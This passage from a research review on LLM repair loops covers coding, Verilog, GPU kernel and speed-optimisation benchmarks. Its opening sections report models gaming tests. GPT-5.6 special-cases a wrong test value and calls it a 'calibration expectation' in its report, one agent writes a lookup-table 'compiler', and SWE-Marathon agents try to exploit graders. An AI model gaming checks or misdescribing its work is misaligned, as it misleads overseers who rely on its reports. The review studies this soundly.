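A pass doesn't necessarily mean the model cheated. In one published example, an error message must match both `random_attr` and `prop`. The testing tool accepts a match anywhere in the message, so an honest fix that happened to mention both words would pass. Zhong and colleagues removed tasks that the developers' fix or an empty change could pass, but that check wouldn't catch this case.

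Averaged over all models, a repair loop that allowed several submissions with feedback raised the score on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered honest scores. Making the tests read-only kept honest scores higher than hiding them did, but stopped only the cheating that relied on editing them. Letting GPT-5 end the session by flagging the task for a person cut its cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9%.

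Newer models differ greatly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the task description. Every model worked on each task six times, under prompts that varied in how much pressure they applied and whether they mentioned a human auditor.

| Model | Cheated, out of 120 | Of those, explained the conflict clearly |
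|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

One test wrongly expected 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 added a special case for 100°C and described it in its report as the test suite's "explicit 100°C calibration expectation". A reader who didn't know the correct conversion might well mistake this for a feature.

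The cheating was partly due to the prompt, which required code that follows the description but also defined acceptance as passing all tests, without specifying which took priority. When Ozer and Nti added a short instruction that the description takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Most of these models could evidently detect the conflict and had favoured the tests. A repair loop encourages this because it continues until the tests pass. Among the three cheating models in the original sample, a prompt describing repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, although the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results.

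On larger projects, code can pass the visible tests and still be far from working. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build whole programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the description already requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

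Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Further rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent did cheat by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But an agent can also build each feature honestly and fail to make them work together, as human programmers often do. Both failures make the visible tests equally misleading, but they need different remedies. Instructions like Ozer and Nti's may stop a model from writing lookup tables, while detecting features that don't work together requires tests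 that combine them.

Careful checking can catch deliberate shortcuts even on very long tasks. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents work for hours, which gives them time to search the testing system for weaknesses. On 15 of the 20 audited tasks, at least one agent tried to exploit the checks, but no attempt earned credit. Attempting an exploit took less work, using only 5 to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

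## Chip design code checked by compilers and testbenches

A company can usually fix faulty software with an update, but a faulty chip may have to go back to the factory, so chip designers spend much of their effort on checking. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that checking takes 60 to 70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. A repair loop can take its feedback from the tools used for this checking, which are older than language models.

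Engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog. A Verilog module has inputs and outputs like a function, but it doesn't run from top to bottom. It describes parts that all work at the same time. Some of these parts are registers, which store values and change them when a clock signal ticks:

```
always @(posedge clk) begin
  a <= b;
  b <= a;
end
```

At every tick, each register reads the other's old value, so the two values swap. In Python, `a = b` followed by `b = a` would leave both variables equal. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards LLM-Powered Verilog RTL Assistant* that models trained mainly on ordinary code often get this kind of timing wrong.

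A testbench is code that feeds inputs to the circuit over time and compares its outputs with the correct ones. A simulator runs the testbench and circuit together and can record a waveform, which is in effect a table with a row for each signal and a column for each moment. A circuit that produces the right value one clock cycle late is still wrong, and the waveform shows the delay. The loop in *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) compares the waveforms of the generated and reference circuits cycle by cycle and flags the first mismatch.

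### Compiler errors and simulation mismatches

Verilog repair usually has two loops. The model first uses the compiler's messages to fix the syntax, and once the code compiles, it uses the simulator's messages to fix the behaviour. Thakur, Blocklove and colleagues (2023) tested AutoChip, an early system with both loops, on 120 exercises from the teaching website HDLBits, with up to ten repairs.

In one exercise, the circuit has to join six 5-bit inputs into a 30-bit string, add two 1 bits at the end, and split the result into four 8-bit outputs, w, x, y and z. GPT-3.5's first program failed 25 of 26 tests. With the string's bits numbered from 29 down to 0, w should be bits 29 to 22. The next three programs used bits 23 to 16 for w, then 27 to 20, then 28 to 21. They passed 2 tests, then 10, then about half.

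For each failed test, the message contained the inputs, the model's outputs and the correct outputs. This is one of the mismatches from the fourth program:

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's circuit | 00000000 | 00000000 | 00000001 | 00000011 |
| Correct | 00000000 | 00000000 | 00000000 | 10000011 |

A single 1 is at the end of y when it should be at the start of z, so everything is one place off. The fifth program avoided the counting problem by adding the two 1 bits to the string before cutting it, and it passed every test.

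The next table shows how the mix of outcomes changed, in percent, from the first attempt to the end of the loop.

| Model | Correct | Wrong in simulation | Doesn't compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, ten repairs | 32.5 → 47.5 | 36.7 → 50.8 | 30.8 → 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5, ten repairs | 26.5 → 37.5 | 40.5 → 57.5 | 33.1 → 5.0 |
| GPT-4, five repairs | 60.8 → 81.2 | 19.2 → 12.5 | 20.0 → 7.3 |

The two weaker models fixed nearly all of their syntax errors, but many of the repaired programs then failed in simulation. For GPT-3.5, compile errors fell by 28 points, but the share of correct programs rose by only 11 points.

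The paper's headline score of 89%, for GPT-3.5 with one final query to GPT-4, is doubtful. With one repair, the same two models scored 85.1% on pass@1 but 65.4% on pass@5, and five attempts can't have a lower chance of success than one.

*RTLFixer* (2023) addresses only syntax errors, which it reports as about 55% of the errors in generated Verilog. Its loop adds written guidance, retrieved from a database, to the compiler's message. It fixed between 41% and 98.5% of syntax errors, depending on the quality of the feedback. Fixing syntax alone raised pass@1 from 26.7% to 36.8% on VerilogEval-Human, a benchmark of 156 problems adapted from HDLBits.

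Newer models also run into the compiler's limits. In *Inference-Time Scaling in Agentic Hardware Verification Workflows* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote testbenches for circuits that follow a communication protocol. Raw tool feedback got the testbenches to compile, but they still broke the protocol's rules, and the compiler reported no further errors. On the main test circuit, raw feedback raised the quality score by 0.23 at a cost of about $0.77. A structured report that identified the protocol fault then raised it by 0.61 for another $0.14.

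### Repair or more candidates

*Automatically Improving LLM-based Verilog Generation using EDA Tool Feedback* (Blocklove, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by AutoChip's developers, compared repair with independent attempts at equal numbers of model queries. In the repair loop, the model wrote five candidates per round. The loop ranked those that ran by the share of output samples that were correct, and based the next five on the best one. This ranking can mislead, because a circuit that never sets a signal to 1 scores almost perfectly if that signal should nearly always be 0.

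The feedback was less detailed than in 2023. A typical message was "Output done has 524 mismatches. First mismatch occurred at time 20130." This message contains no expected value that a model could copy.

Eleven rounds of five candidates make 55 queries. These are the percentages of VerilogEval-Human problems solved:

| Model | Eleven rounds with feedback | 55 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
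| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71.8 | 73.1 |

GPT-4o solved nine more problems with feedback than with independent attempts, at 34% lower cost. This cost comparison is fairer than Arimbur's on HumanEval because both methods stopped at the first design that passed. The other differences between the two methods are small. On the easier version of the benchmark, GPT-3.5's score fell from 87.4% with 30 independent attempts to 85.3% with 55, so separate runs can differ by at least two points.

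GPT-4o's advantage also depended on having several candidates. With one candidate per round, it solved 75.6% of the problems in 11 rounds, compared with 75.0% in ten independent attempts. This fits the earlier finding from repair trees that repair works better with more drafts to choose from.

### Rules taken from a working circuit

A count of mismatches doesn't show what the circuit should have done. In *RTLuminate*, Ardakani, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply this information with assertions, rules about a circuit that the simulator can check as it runs. They used small open models of 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, which a company can run on its own machines without sending its designs to an outside service.

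The example circuit has three one-bit inputs, a, b and c, and one output. A grid called a Karnaugh map, included in the task, shows the correct output for every combination of inputs. The output should be 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise.

Before the model writes anything, an existing tool called HARM analyses a recorded simulation of a correct reference circuit. HARM doesn't use a language model. It looks for rules that held throughout the recording, and here it found four:

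- If a is 1, the output is 1.
- If b is 1, the output is 1.
- If c is 1, the output is 1.
- If all three are 0, the output is 0.

Qwen2.5-Coder 3B then wrote this line:

`assign out = (a & b) | (~a & ~b & c);`

The output is 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c is the only input that is 1. This output is wrong for four of the eight input combinations. In simulation, the first three rules failed. Each failure record contained the broken rule, the time and the values of all the signals. One record showed an output of 0 when a was 0 and b and c were 1.

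The loop doesn't return these records directly. It first asks the same model to summarise them, and the model wrote that the output must be 1 whenever a, b or c is 1. The next prompt contained the task, the failed program and this summary. The model replied with the correct circuit:

`assign out = a | b | c;`

The grid in the original prompt already defined this circuit completely. The four rules in the feedback restated the grid in a form that the model could easily turn into code, without adding any information about the task.

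After up to five repairs of each of five candidates, the 14B Qwen model's score on VerilogEval-Human rose from 51.9% to 71.2%, and the 7B model's from 46.2% to 60.3%. The largest gain in the study was 34.6 points, for two other models with one candidate and up to ten repairs. These figures compare repair with first attempts only. For the two smallest Qwen models, Ardakani and colleagues also tested other feedback with the same number of rounds:

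| Five candidates per problem | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts only | 12.2 | 25.6 |
| Retries, told only that the design was wrong | 16.7 | 39.1 |
| Broken rules, without a summary | 20.5 | 43.6 |
| Compiler and simulator messages | 21.8 | 44.9 |
| Summary of the broken rules | 28.2 | 51.9 |

Retries without error details account for 13.5 points of the 3B model's 26-point gain, and the summarised feedback accounts for the other 12.8. Most of the 1.5B model's gain came from the feedback. The retries may have been weaker than necessary, since one of the five candidates always used greedy decoding and could easily repeat itself.

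Failed assertions alone worked slightly worse as feedback than ordinary simulator messages, so the summary seems to have mattered more than the assertions. A summary of the simulator messages might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test one. Writing a summary gives the model a chance to reason before it writes code, which helped with HumanEval repairs too.

More detailed feedback also did better in *SpecLoop* (2026), where a model writes a specification for an existing circuit and the loop checks whether a circuit rebuilt from that specification matches the original. Full diagnoses scored best in nine of 12 settings and a verdict alone in four, with one apparent tie counted in both totals.

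RTLuminate's main limitation is that it needs a correct circuit to take the rules from. This also makes its comparison with larger models uneven. The 14B model's 71.2% is higher than the 63.9% listed for GPT-4o with five attempts, but the 14B model could write up to 30 programs and received feedback derived from the correct circuit.

### A reference model in Python

Someone designing a new circuit has no correct version to compare it with. A model can write the testbench, but *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025) reports that generated testbenches were so poor that AutoChip now requires the user to supply one.

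Models are much better at Python than at Verilog. *AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) therefore has GPT-4 write a Python program that behaves like the circuit, along with test inputs. If the inputs exercise less than 85% of the Python program's lines, the loop shows GPT-4 the missed lines, and GPT-4 writes more inputs. A second model then writes the Verilog. The loop simulates the Verilog on the same inputs and returns any differences between its outputs and the Python program's.

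On VerilogEval-Human, 96% of the Python programs were correct. This loop raised GPT-4's pass@1 from 43.5% to 77.2%. GPT-4's pass@10 without the loop was 58.9%, so extra attempts are unlikely to explain the gain unless the loop ran for far more than ten rounds.

Python has no clock, however, and the example in the paper shows why this matters. The circuit has four states, A to D, and moves between them according to its input. Its output is 1 in state D and 0 in the others. The Python program moves to the next state at each tick but sets the output for the state it has just left. With the paper's test inputs, this gives:

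| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State after the tick | B | B | C | D | C | A | B |
| Python output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit output after the tick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the testbench reads the circuit just before each tick, the two agree. If it reads just after, a correct circuit fails at ticks 4 and 5. The first set of test inputs, 1, 1, 0, never reaches state D, so it couldn't have revealed the difference.

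*Faver* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a Python template that handles timing. Stored variables replace registers, and each clock tick becomes one call to a function named `step`. The model plans the tests and writes the input sequences, while fixed code adds reset signals and keeps values within the allowed number of bits.

They also tested an ordinary Python checker without the template. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of five designs was correct:

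| Model and benchmark | Independent attempts | Feedback from ordinary Python checker | Feedback from Faver |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, VerilogEval | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| Kimi K2, VerilogEval | 79 | 81 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RTLLM | 77 | 80 | 89 |
| Kimi K2, RTLLM | 77 | 77 | 83 |

Feedback from the ordinary checker was hardly better than no feedback. Faver's feedback helped both models, especially on RTLLM, a set of larger designs. RTLLM has at most 50 problems, so each one accounts for at least two percentage points of the score.

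In both studies, the choice of test inputs made a large difference. Faver's method of writing the reference program gained an average of 2.75 points on its own, while the full system, which also generates the test inputs, gained up to 12 points. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4, 22 to 29% of the designs that passed the first set of tests were wrong. That share fell below 9% after the model added inputs for the lines the first set had missed.

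### The arithmetic of an unreliable checker

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are right. The checker accepts 90% of the right programs and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 60 right programs | 54 | 6 |
| 40 wrong programs | 8 | 32 |

It accepts 62 programs, and 54 of these are right, which is 87%. Mu and colleagues give the general formula. If x is the share of programs that are right, and the checker accepts a share a of the right programs and a share b of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted programs that are right is

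xa / (xa + (1 − x)b).

This is higher than x whenever a is greater than b, so even a poor checker improves the selection if it accepts right programs more often than wrong ones.

Retrying without feedback is enough to produce the improvement from 60% to 87%. Suppose the model tries again after each rejection and has a 60% chance of writing a correct program each time. Within five attempts, the checker will almost certainly accept a program, and that program has an 87% chance of being correct. With a perfect checker, five attempts would succeed 99% of the time. This checker sometimes accepts incorrect programs, and the loop stops at the first program it accepts, so allowing more attempts doesn't help. The table for Faver therefore counts a success if any of the five designs is correct, which separates the effect of feedback from the benefit of choosing a better design at the end.

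The checker's mistakes also put false errors in the feedback. Six of the 38 rejected programs are correct, so about one error message in six is about working code. That share grows as the model improves. If 95 of the 100 programs are correct, the same checker rejects 9.5 correct programs and 4 wrong ones on average, so about 70% of the error messages are about working code. Nearly 99% of the accepted programs are correct in this case, but a repair prompted by a false error could break a good design.

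### When the tests and the code share a misreading

The formula treats b as a fixed number, but b depends on which mistakes the model makes. As with agents that write both a bug fix and its test, one misunderstanding can make the circuit and its test wrong in the same way, which raises b. In the example above, if the checker accepted 60% of wrong programs, only 69% of the accepted programs would be right. If it accepted 90% of wrong programs, 60% of the accepted programs would be right, the same as without a checker.

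This can easily happen with a timing requirement. Huang and colleagues give the example of a multiplier that works in stages, so its result appears several clock ticks after the inputs. If no testbench is available, their system prompts the model to write one based on the Verilog it has generated, then trace a test case through the code. The test checks that 3 × 5 gives 15, so it can catch a multiplication error. But if the model gets the delay wrong in the Verilog, it may write a test that waits for the same wrong number of ticks.

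Rewriting tests during the loop can also let wrong designs pass. Mu and colleagues criticise an earlier system for repeatedly revising its testbench using the circuit's own outputs, which made the tests match the circuit more closely and let more wrong designs through. High coverage doesn't prevent this, because a test can run every line of a Python reference program that contains a wrong rule. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues warn more generally that assertions, tests and repairs can all pass the available checks without matching what the designer intended.

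Some systems try to make the mistakes more independent. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026) describes two that start from a specification alone. ChipMATE has separate agents write the Verilog and a Python reference, then checks them against each other. NoTB has models from several families write the circuit, then finds designs that agree using formal equivalence checking, which can prove that two circuits behave identically. Different models are less likely to make the same random mistake, but they may all misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

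## GPU kernels and feedback about speed

In most of the loops above, a program is finished once it passes its tests. A GPU kernel must also run faster than the correct program that already exists for the same job.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. A kernel is a function that runs on a GPU, with many threads running the same code on different parts of the data. AI models spend much of their running time in kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication. Most programmers never write kernels, because libraries such as PyTorch supply ones that experts have tuned for each chip.

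GPU code can often run faster if it uses memory better. A GPU has a large slow memory and a small fast one. PyTorch normally runs one operation at a time, and each operation reads its input from slow memory and writes its result back. To compute x / (1 + |x|) for a list of numbers, it takes the absolute values, adds 1 and divides, each in a separate pass. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps and writes the answer once. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a kernel of this kind that ran 1.3 times as fast as PyTorch's version.

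### Correct but too slow

KernelBench has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. The model receives a PyTorch program and writes a replacement with its own kernels. The evaluator compares the outputs of both on five random inputs, then times each program 100 times. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the replacement's time, so 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast. The score is

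fast_p = (1/N) Σ 1[kernel i is correct and speedup_i > p],

where N is the number of tasks and the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and gets six right, with speedups of 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.6. Then fast_0, the share of correct kernels, is 60%. Only three kernels beat PyTorch, so fast_1 is 30%, and fast_2 is 10%. Unlike the pass-or-fail time limits in programming contests, p can rise as models improve.

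One of DeepSeek-R1's runs shows that a correct kernel can still be very slow. The task was a two-dimensional convolution, which slides small filters across an image. PyTorch takes 0.47 milliseconds to run it.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in ms | 9.1 | error | 1.57 | error | 1.83 | 1.43 | error | 1.13 | error | 1.46 |

The first kernel computed the output channels one after another. It was correct, so an ordinary repair loop would have stopped there. By round three the model had spread the channels across threads, which made the kernel almost six times as fast. Four later optimization attempts didn't compile, but the model recovered in the next round each time. The best kernel still took 2.4 times as long as PyTorch, so this task counts towards fast_0 but not fast_1. The last kernel was slower than the one from round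 eight, which is why KernelBench scores the best kernel of the run instead of the final one.

### Ten calls per task

A profiler measures a program as it runs. PyTorch's profiler lists the time spent on each operation. More detailed profilers, such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, provide hundreds of measurements, including how busy the arithmetic units are and how much data moves to and from memory.

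To test whether such information helps, Ouyang and colleagues gave three models ten calls per task. The models either made ten independent attempts or worked through ten rounds with their previous kernel in the prompt. In some runs, the prompt also contained an execution report with compiler errors, the result of the correctness check and, for a correct kernel, its running time. Other runs added the profiler's output to that report. The table gives fast_1 in percent.

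| Model and tasks | One attempt | Ten independent attempts | Previous kernel only | With execution report | With report and profiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, single operations | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, single operations | 6 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1, single operations | 12 | not run | 18 | 41 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, sequences | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, sequences | 4 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
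| DeepSeek-R1, sequences | 36 | not run | 44 | 62 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, networks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, networks | 8 | 14 | 14 | 22 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, networks | 2 | not run | 4 | 12 | 18 |

R1 gained by far the most, but it can't be compared with independent attempts because its online service had no temperature setting. The column where R1 saw only its previous kernel is a partial substitute. Ten rounds without an execution report raised R1's score by 2 to 8 points, and adding the report raised it by another 8 to 23. The content of the report therefore mattered, at least for a model that could already see its old kernel. Fresh attempts might have done better than that column suggests, because seeing an old kernel can anchor a model to it.

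For the other two models, Ouyang and colleagues count refinement as the better method in five of six cases. That count uses the best of the three refinement columns in each case. If we use the last column throughout, refinement is better in four cases, tied in one and worse in one. On sequences of operations, DeepSeek-V3 reached 14% with ten independent attempts and no more than 7% with any form of refinement. For these two models, the profiler's output raised three scores and lowered three. Many of the differences amount to only a few tasks.

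With the report and profiler, R1 produced a correct kernel for 95% of the single operations, up from 67% with one attempt, but its kernels were faster than PyTorch on only 43% of the operations. Nearly all the kernels that remained wrong compiled but returned incorrect values, and the report contains less detail about an incorrect value than about a crash.

Some incorrect kernels may pass the correctness test. Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, point out that KernelBench tolerates an absolute error of 0.01, which is too loose when the correct values are small. If every output should be about 0.005, a kernel that returns only zeros can pass, and it will be very fast. They removed tasks that allowed such shortcuts or had inefficient PyTorch versions, and kept 111 of the 250.

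### How an average can fall while every kernel is kept

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that refinement makes more kernels correct but lowers their average speed. Its 176 tasks use Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. One tested system, GEAK, ran DeepSeek-V3.2 for three rounds with four candidates per round.

| GEAK | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels that compile | 52.3% | 68.8% |
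| Correct kernels | 18.2% | 30.7% |
| Average speedup of the correct kernels | 1.58 | 1.44 |

The average speedup covers only correct kernels, so each round averages over a different set. Two kernels with speedups of 2.0 and 1.2 have an average of 1.6. If the loop then fixes a third kernel, which has a speedup of 1.0, the average drops to 1.4, although the first two haven't changed.

This effect can account for the whole decline. In round one, 32 kernels were correct, and by round three 54 were. Kernels rescued in the second round had an average speedup of 1.16, and those rescued in the third had 1.32. If the second round rescued 13 kernels and the third rescued nine, the averages come to

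(32 × 1.58 + 13 × 1.16) / 45 = 1.46

(45 × 1.46 + 9 × 1.32) / 54 = 1.44,

which match the published figures. Someone using GEAK would have 22 more working kernels and would have lost nothing. Fast_1 can't fall in this way, because it divides by all tasks, including the failed ones.

The same arithmetic also implies that the kernels that already worked did not improve. Wang and colleagues compared 352 pairs of successive programs and found that few edits were aimed at speed, which explains the lack of improvement. In 102 pairs nothing substantial had changed, and in another 101 the edits corrected masks, the conditions that stop threads from reading past the end of the data.

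Mask errors are one example of what the loop has to repair. One task asks for the average of eˣ over a list. Threads work in fixed-size blocks, so a list of five numbers in a block of eight leaves three empty places. GEAK's kernel filled these with zeros, which would be harmless in a plain sum, and then applied the exponential. Because e⁰ is 1, every empty place added 1 to the total.

The rescued kernels may be slower partly because their tasks are harder for anyone. But the repair was clearly poor in one task, which was to choose values from arrays of different shapes. GEAK's first program didn't compile, and its second matched up the wrong elements. The third was correct but took 13 times as long as PyTorch (a speedup of 0.076) because it recalculated the position of every element step by step. Wang and colleagues expect that further rounds wouldn't reverse the decline in average speed,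 but GEAK ran only three. They also list an overall speedup of 1.15 for GEAK, without explaining why it differs from 1.44.

### What to measure

If a loop's messages mainly help with correctness, better measurements might help with speed. *Less Is More* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this without a loop on 48 KernelBench kernels. GPT-5.6 Sol received a working Triton kernel and rewrote it once in every condition except the last, which allowed more attempts. The prompts differed only in the profiler measurements they included.

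| Measurements in the prompt | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 1.197 |
| A randomly chosen set | 1.215 |
| The same set for every kernel | 1.314 |
| A set chosen for each kernel by AutoProfiler | 1.379 |
| The set that turned out best for each kernel | 1.573 |

These are geometric means, which multiply n speedups together and take the nth root. If one kernel is four times as fast and another takes four times as long, their speedups have a geometric mean of 1 but an ordinary average of 2.125. A few huge speedups can dominate an ordinary average. On the 111 filtered KernelBench tasks, KernelFoundry's ordinary average is 2.32 and its geometric mean is 1.38.

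AutoProfiler is a decision tree that the researchers built using a separate collection of 6,000 tasks. It first measures how busy the arithmetic units are and how much data flows from main memory, which shows roughly what is limiting the kernel's speed. For example, if memory is saturated while the arithmetic units are idle, the kernel needs to move less data, perhaps by fusing operations. The tree then collects further measurements depending on the values so far, and the model receives the complete set once.

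Randomly chosen measurements barely helped, so merely having numbers in the prompt doesn't explain the gain. This control is less strict than a placebo message from an unrelated problem, because even the random measurements described the right kernel. The fixed set of measurements produced nearly two thirds of the gain that AutoProfiler's measurements produced over having none.

The comparison reports speedups for the five conditions but not accuracy. On all of KernelBench, 87.2% of the kernels written with AutoProfiler were correct, but that figure doesn't show whether the measurements changed how often the model broke a kernel. If the averages leave out broken kernels, as the study's main results do, a condition could score higher just because the model failed on kernels that would have been slow.

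The last row of the table is also hard to interpret, because the researchers found the best set of measurements for each kernel by trying several and keeping the fastest result. This gives the model several attempts, and picking the fastest would raise the average even if the measurements were irrelevant. In a related test on 128 kernels, they tried four fixed sets, and each was best for a similar number of kernels (31, 27, 26 and 23). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that different kernels need different measurements, but random variation between rewrites would also produce an even split. Generating four rewrites of each kernel without any measurements would have separated the two explanations.

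AutoProfiler's speedup was highest with its usual four measurements, at 1.370, compared with 1.299 with two, 1.261 with six and 1.231 with eight. The fixed set scored 1.219 in this test but 1.314 in the table above, so small differences in these results may not be meaningful.

A weaker model also benefited from information before its first attempt. Tsou and Wu (2026), in *Correct First, Fast Second*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 30 KernelBench tasks:

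| Method | Correct | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 13% |
| One attempt, with profiler output and advice | 43% | 27% |
| Up to three rounds with error and timing reports | 30% | 10% |

The profiler output listed the slowest operations in the PyTorch program. The advice was to leave matrix multiplication and convolution to PyTorch's own kernels and to fuse the less compute-intensive steps around them. Tsou and Wu wrote this advice after watching an earlier system fail. They didn't test it separately, so it may have helped more than the profiler output did. Three rounds of feedback added nothing. In a more elaborate loop with the same model, raising the number of candidates per round from one to eight increased the share of correct kernels from 3% to 33%.

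### Moving away from the first working kernel

A repair loop can get stuck on a working but slow kernel, much as it can on a failed program. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) examined this tendency outside programming. Models received ten random points on an unknown surface, with the height of each, and suggested where to look next for the lowest point. Every model searched close to the best point so far, even when the prompt told it to explore. This works well on smooth problems with many good answers, but it fails when the best answer is far from where the model is searching.

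Feedback about a failure is also of little use to a model that doesn't know the programming language well enough to act on it. In their kernel experiments, the number of correct kernels generally rose over successive rounds in CUDA, NVIDIA's widely used programming language for GPUs. It fell in TVM IR, a much rarer language, even though the prompt included help with the syntax.

To keep the search broad, KernelFoundry sorts kernels into 64 groups by how they use memory, which algorithm they follow and how their threads cooperate. It keeps the best kernel in each group, even if another group has a faster one, and prompts the model to improve kernels from different groups. On 20 tasks, it reached a geometric mean speedup of 1.66 after ten iterations, compared with 1.20 for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose search system, using the same models. *LLM4LLM* (2026) uses a simpler method, restarting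 with short notes on what the model has learned. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 improved more with these restarts than with a larger budget alone.

People can also redirect coding agents. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry in which agents wrote five kernels for running language models. When the agents stopped making progress, engineers switched models or programming languages, or gave the agents reference code. The five kernels ran 1.12 to 29.68 times as fast as the contest's baseline. A fully automatic system wrote slower versions of all five, and two of those were slower than the baseline. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of human advice, because the automatic system also used a different search method.

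### Speed feedback on ordinary programs

*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends the study of speed from GPU kernels to ordinary software. Its 60 tasks range from single functions to whole repositories. An agent has to make the code faster without changing its behaviour, either in the same language or by rewriting it in another.

Timing a program twice rarely gives the same result, so the evaluator also times the original program against itself. A task counts as solved only if the new version passes all functional tests and its smallest speedup on any workload exceeds the variation expected from noise. In 1,080 runs with six models, 774 programs behaved correctly, but 445 of these weren't measurably faster, including 208 that were slower than the original.

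An agent can misjudge its own progress, as GPT-6 Astra did when working on a tool for YAML, a text format for settings. It timed its new version on a file with 10,000 entries and found that one step took under 20 milliseconds, down from about 1.54 seconds. It then checked that the tests passed and submitted the new version. On the evaluator's workloads, the speedup was 1.146x, just below the noise threshold of 1.157x.

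The researchers tested whether the evaluator's timings would help by giving the same model three rounds on 25 of the tasks. One version of the loop returned the measured speedup as a single number, another returned timings that took noise into account, and a third was a blind retry. The final score came from a different set of workloads than the feedback timings, so a program that was fast only on the inputs timed during the loop would fail.

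| Tasks solved, out of 25 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Measured speedup | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Timings that account for noise | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Timing feedback raised the count from 4 tasks to 10 (16% to 40%), but blind retries raised it from 4 to 8, so retrying accounts for four of the six extra tasks. Wang and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the full rise and write that timing feedback directly resolves the agents' poor judgement of speed. Agents given the more careful timings did slightly worse than agents given none. The average speedup after three rounds was highest with blind retries, at 1.06, compared with 1.04 and 1.05 for the two kinds of feedback.

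The study's significance test (p = 0.031) compares round one with round three in the loop that returned the speedup. Between those rounds, six tasks changed from failure to success and none changed back. The p-value matches the probability that six coin tosses all land on the same side, which is 2 × 0.5⁶. The test shows that three rounds are better than one, which would also be true without feedback.

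In the comparison that matters, feedback solved 10 tasks and blind retries solved 8. The evidence for feedback would be strongest if it solved all 8 of those tasks plus two more, but even then p would be 2 × 0.5², or 0.5. To reach the usual threshold of 0.05, feedback would have had to solve at least six tasks that blind retries missed, and miss none that they solved. With 25 tasks, the experiment could detect only a very large benefit from feedback, so a moderate one remains quite possible.

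Even in the blind retries, agents could run and time their own code, as they did in 58% of the main runs. The experiment therefore measures how much the evaluator's timings add to the agent's own. Careful measurement by the agent may matter more than the evaluator's timings. In the main runs, agents that repeated their measurements at least ten times solved 42.6% of the tasks, compared with 21.5% for the rest. But the agents chose how often to measure, so some of that gap may come from differences between the models and the tasks.

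## Fluid simulations repaired from solver logs

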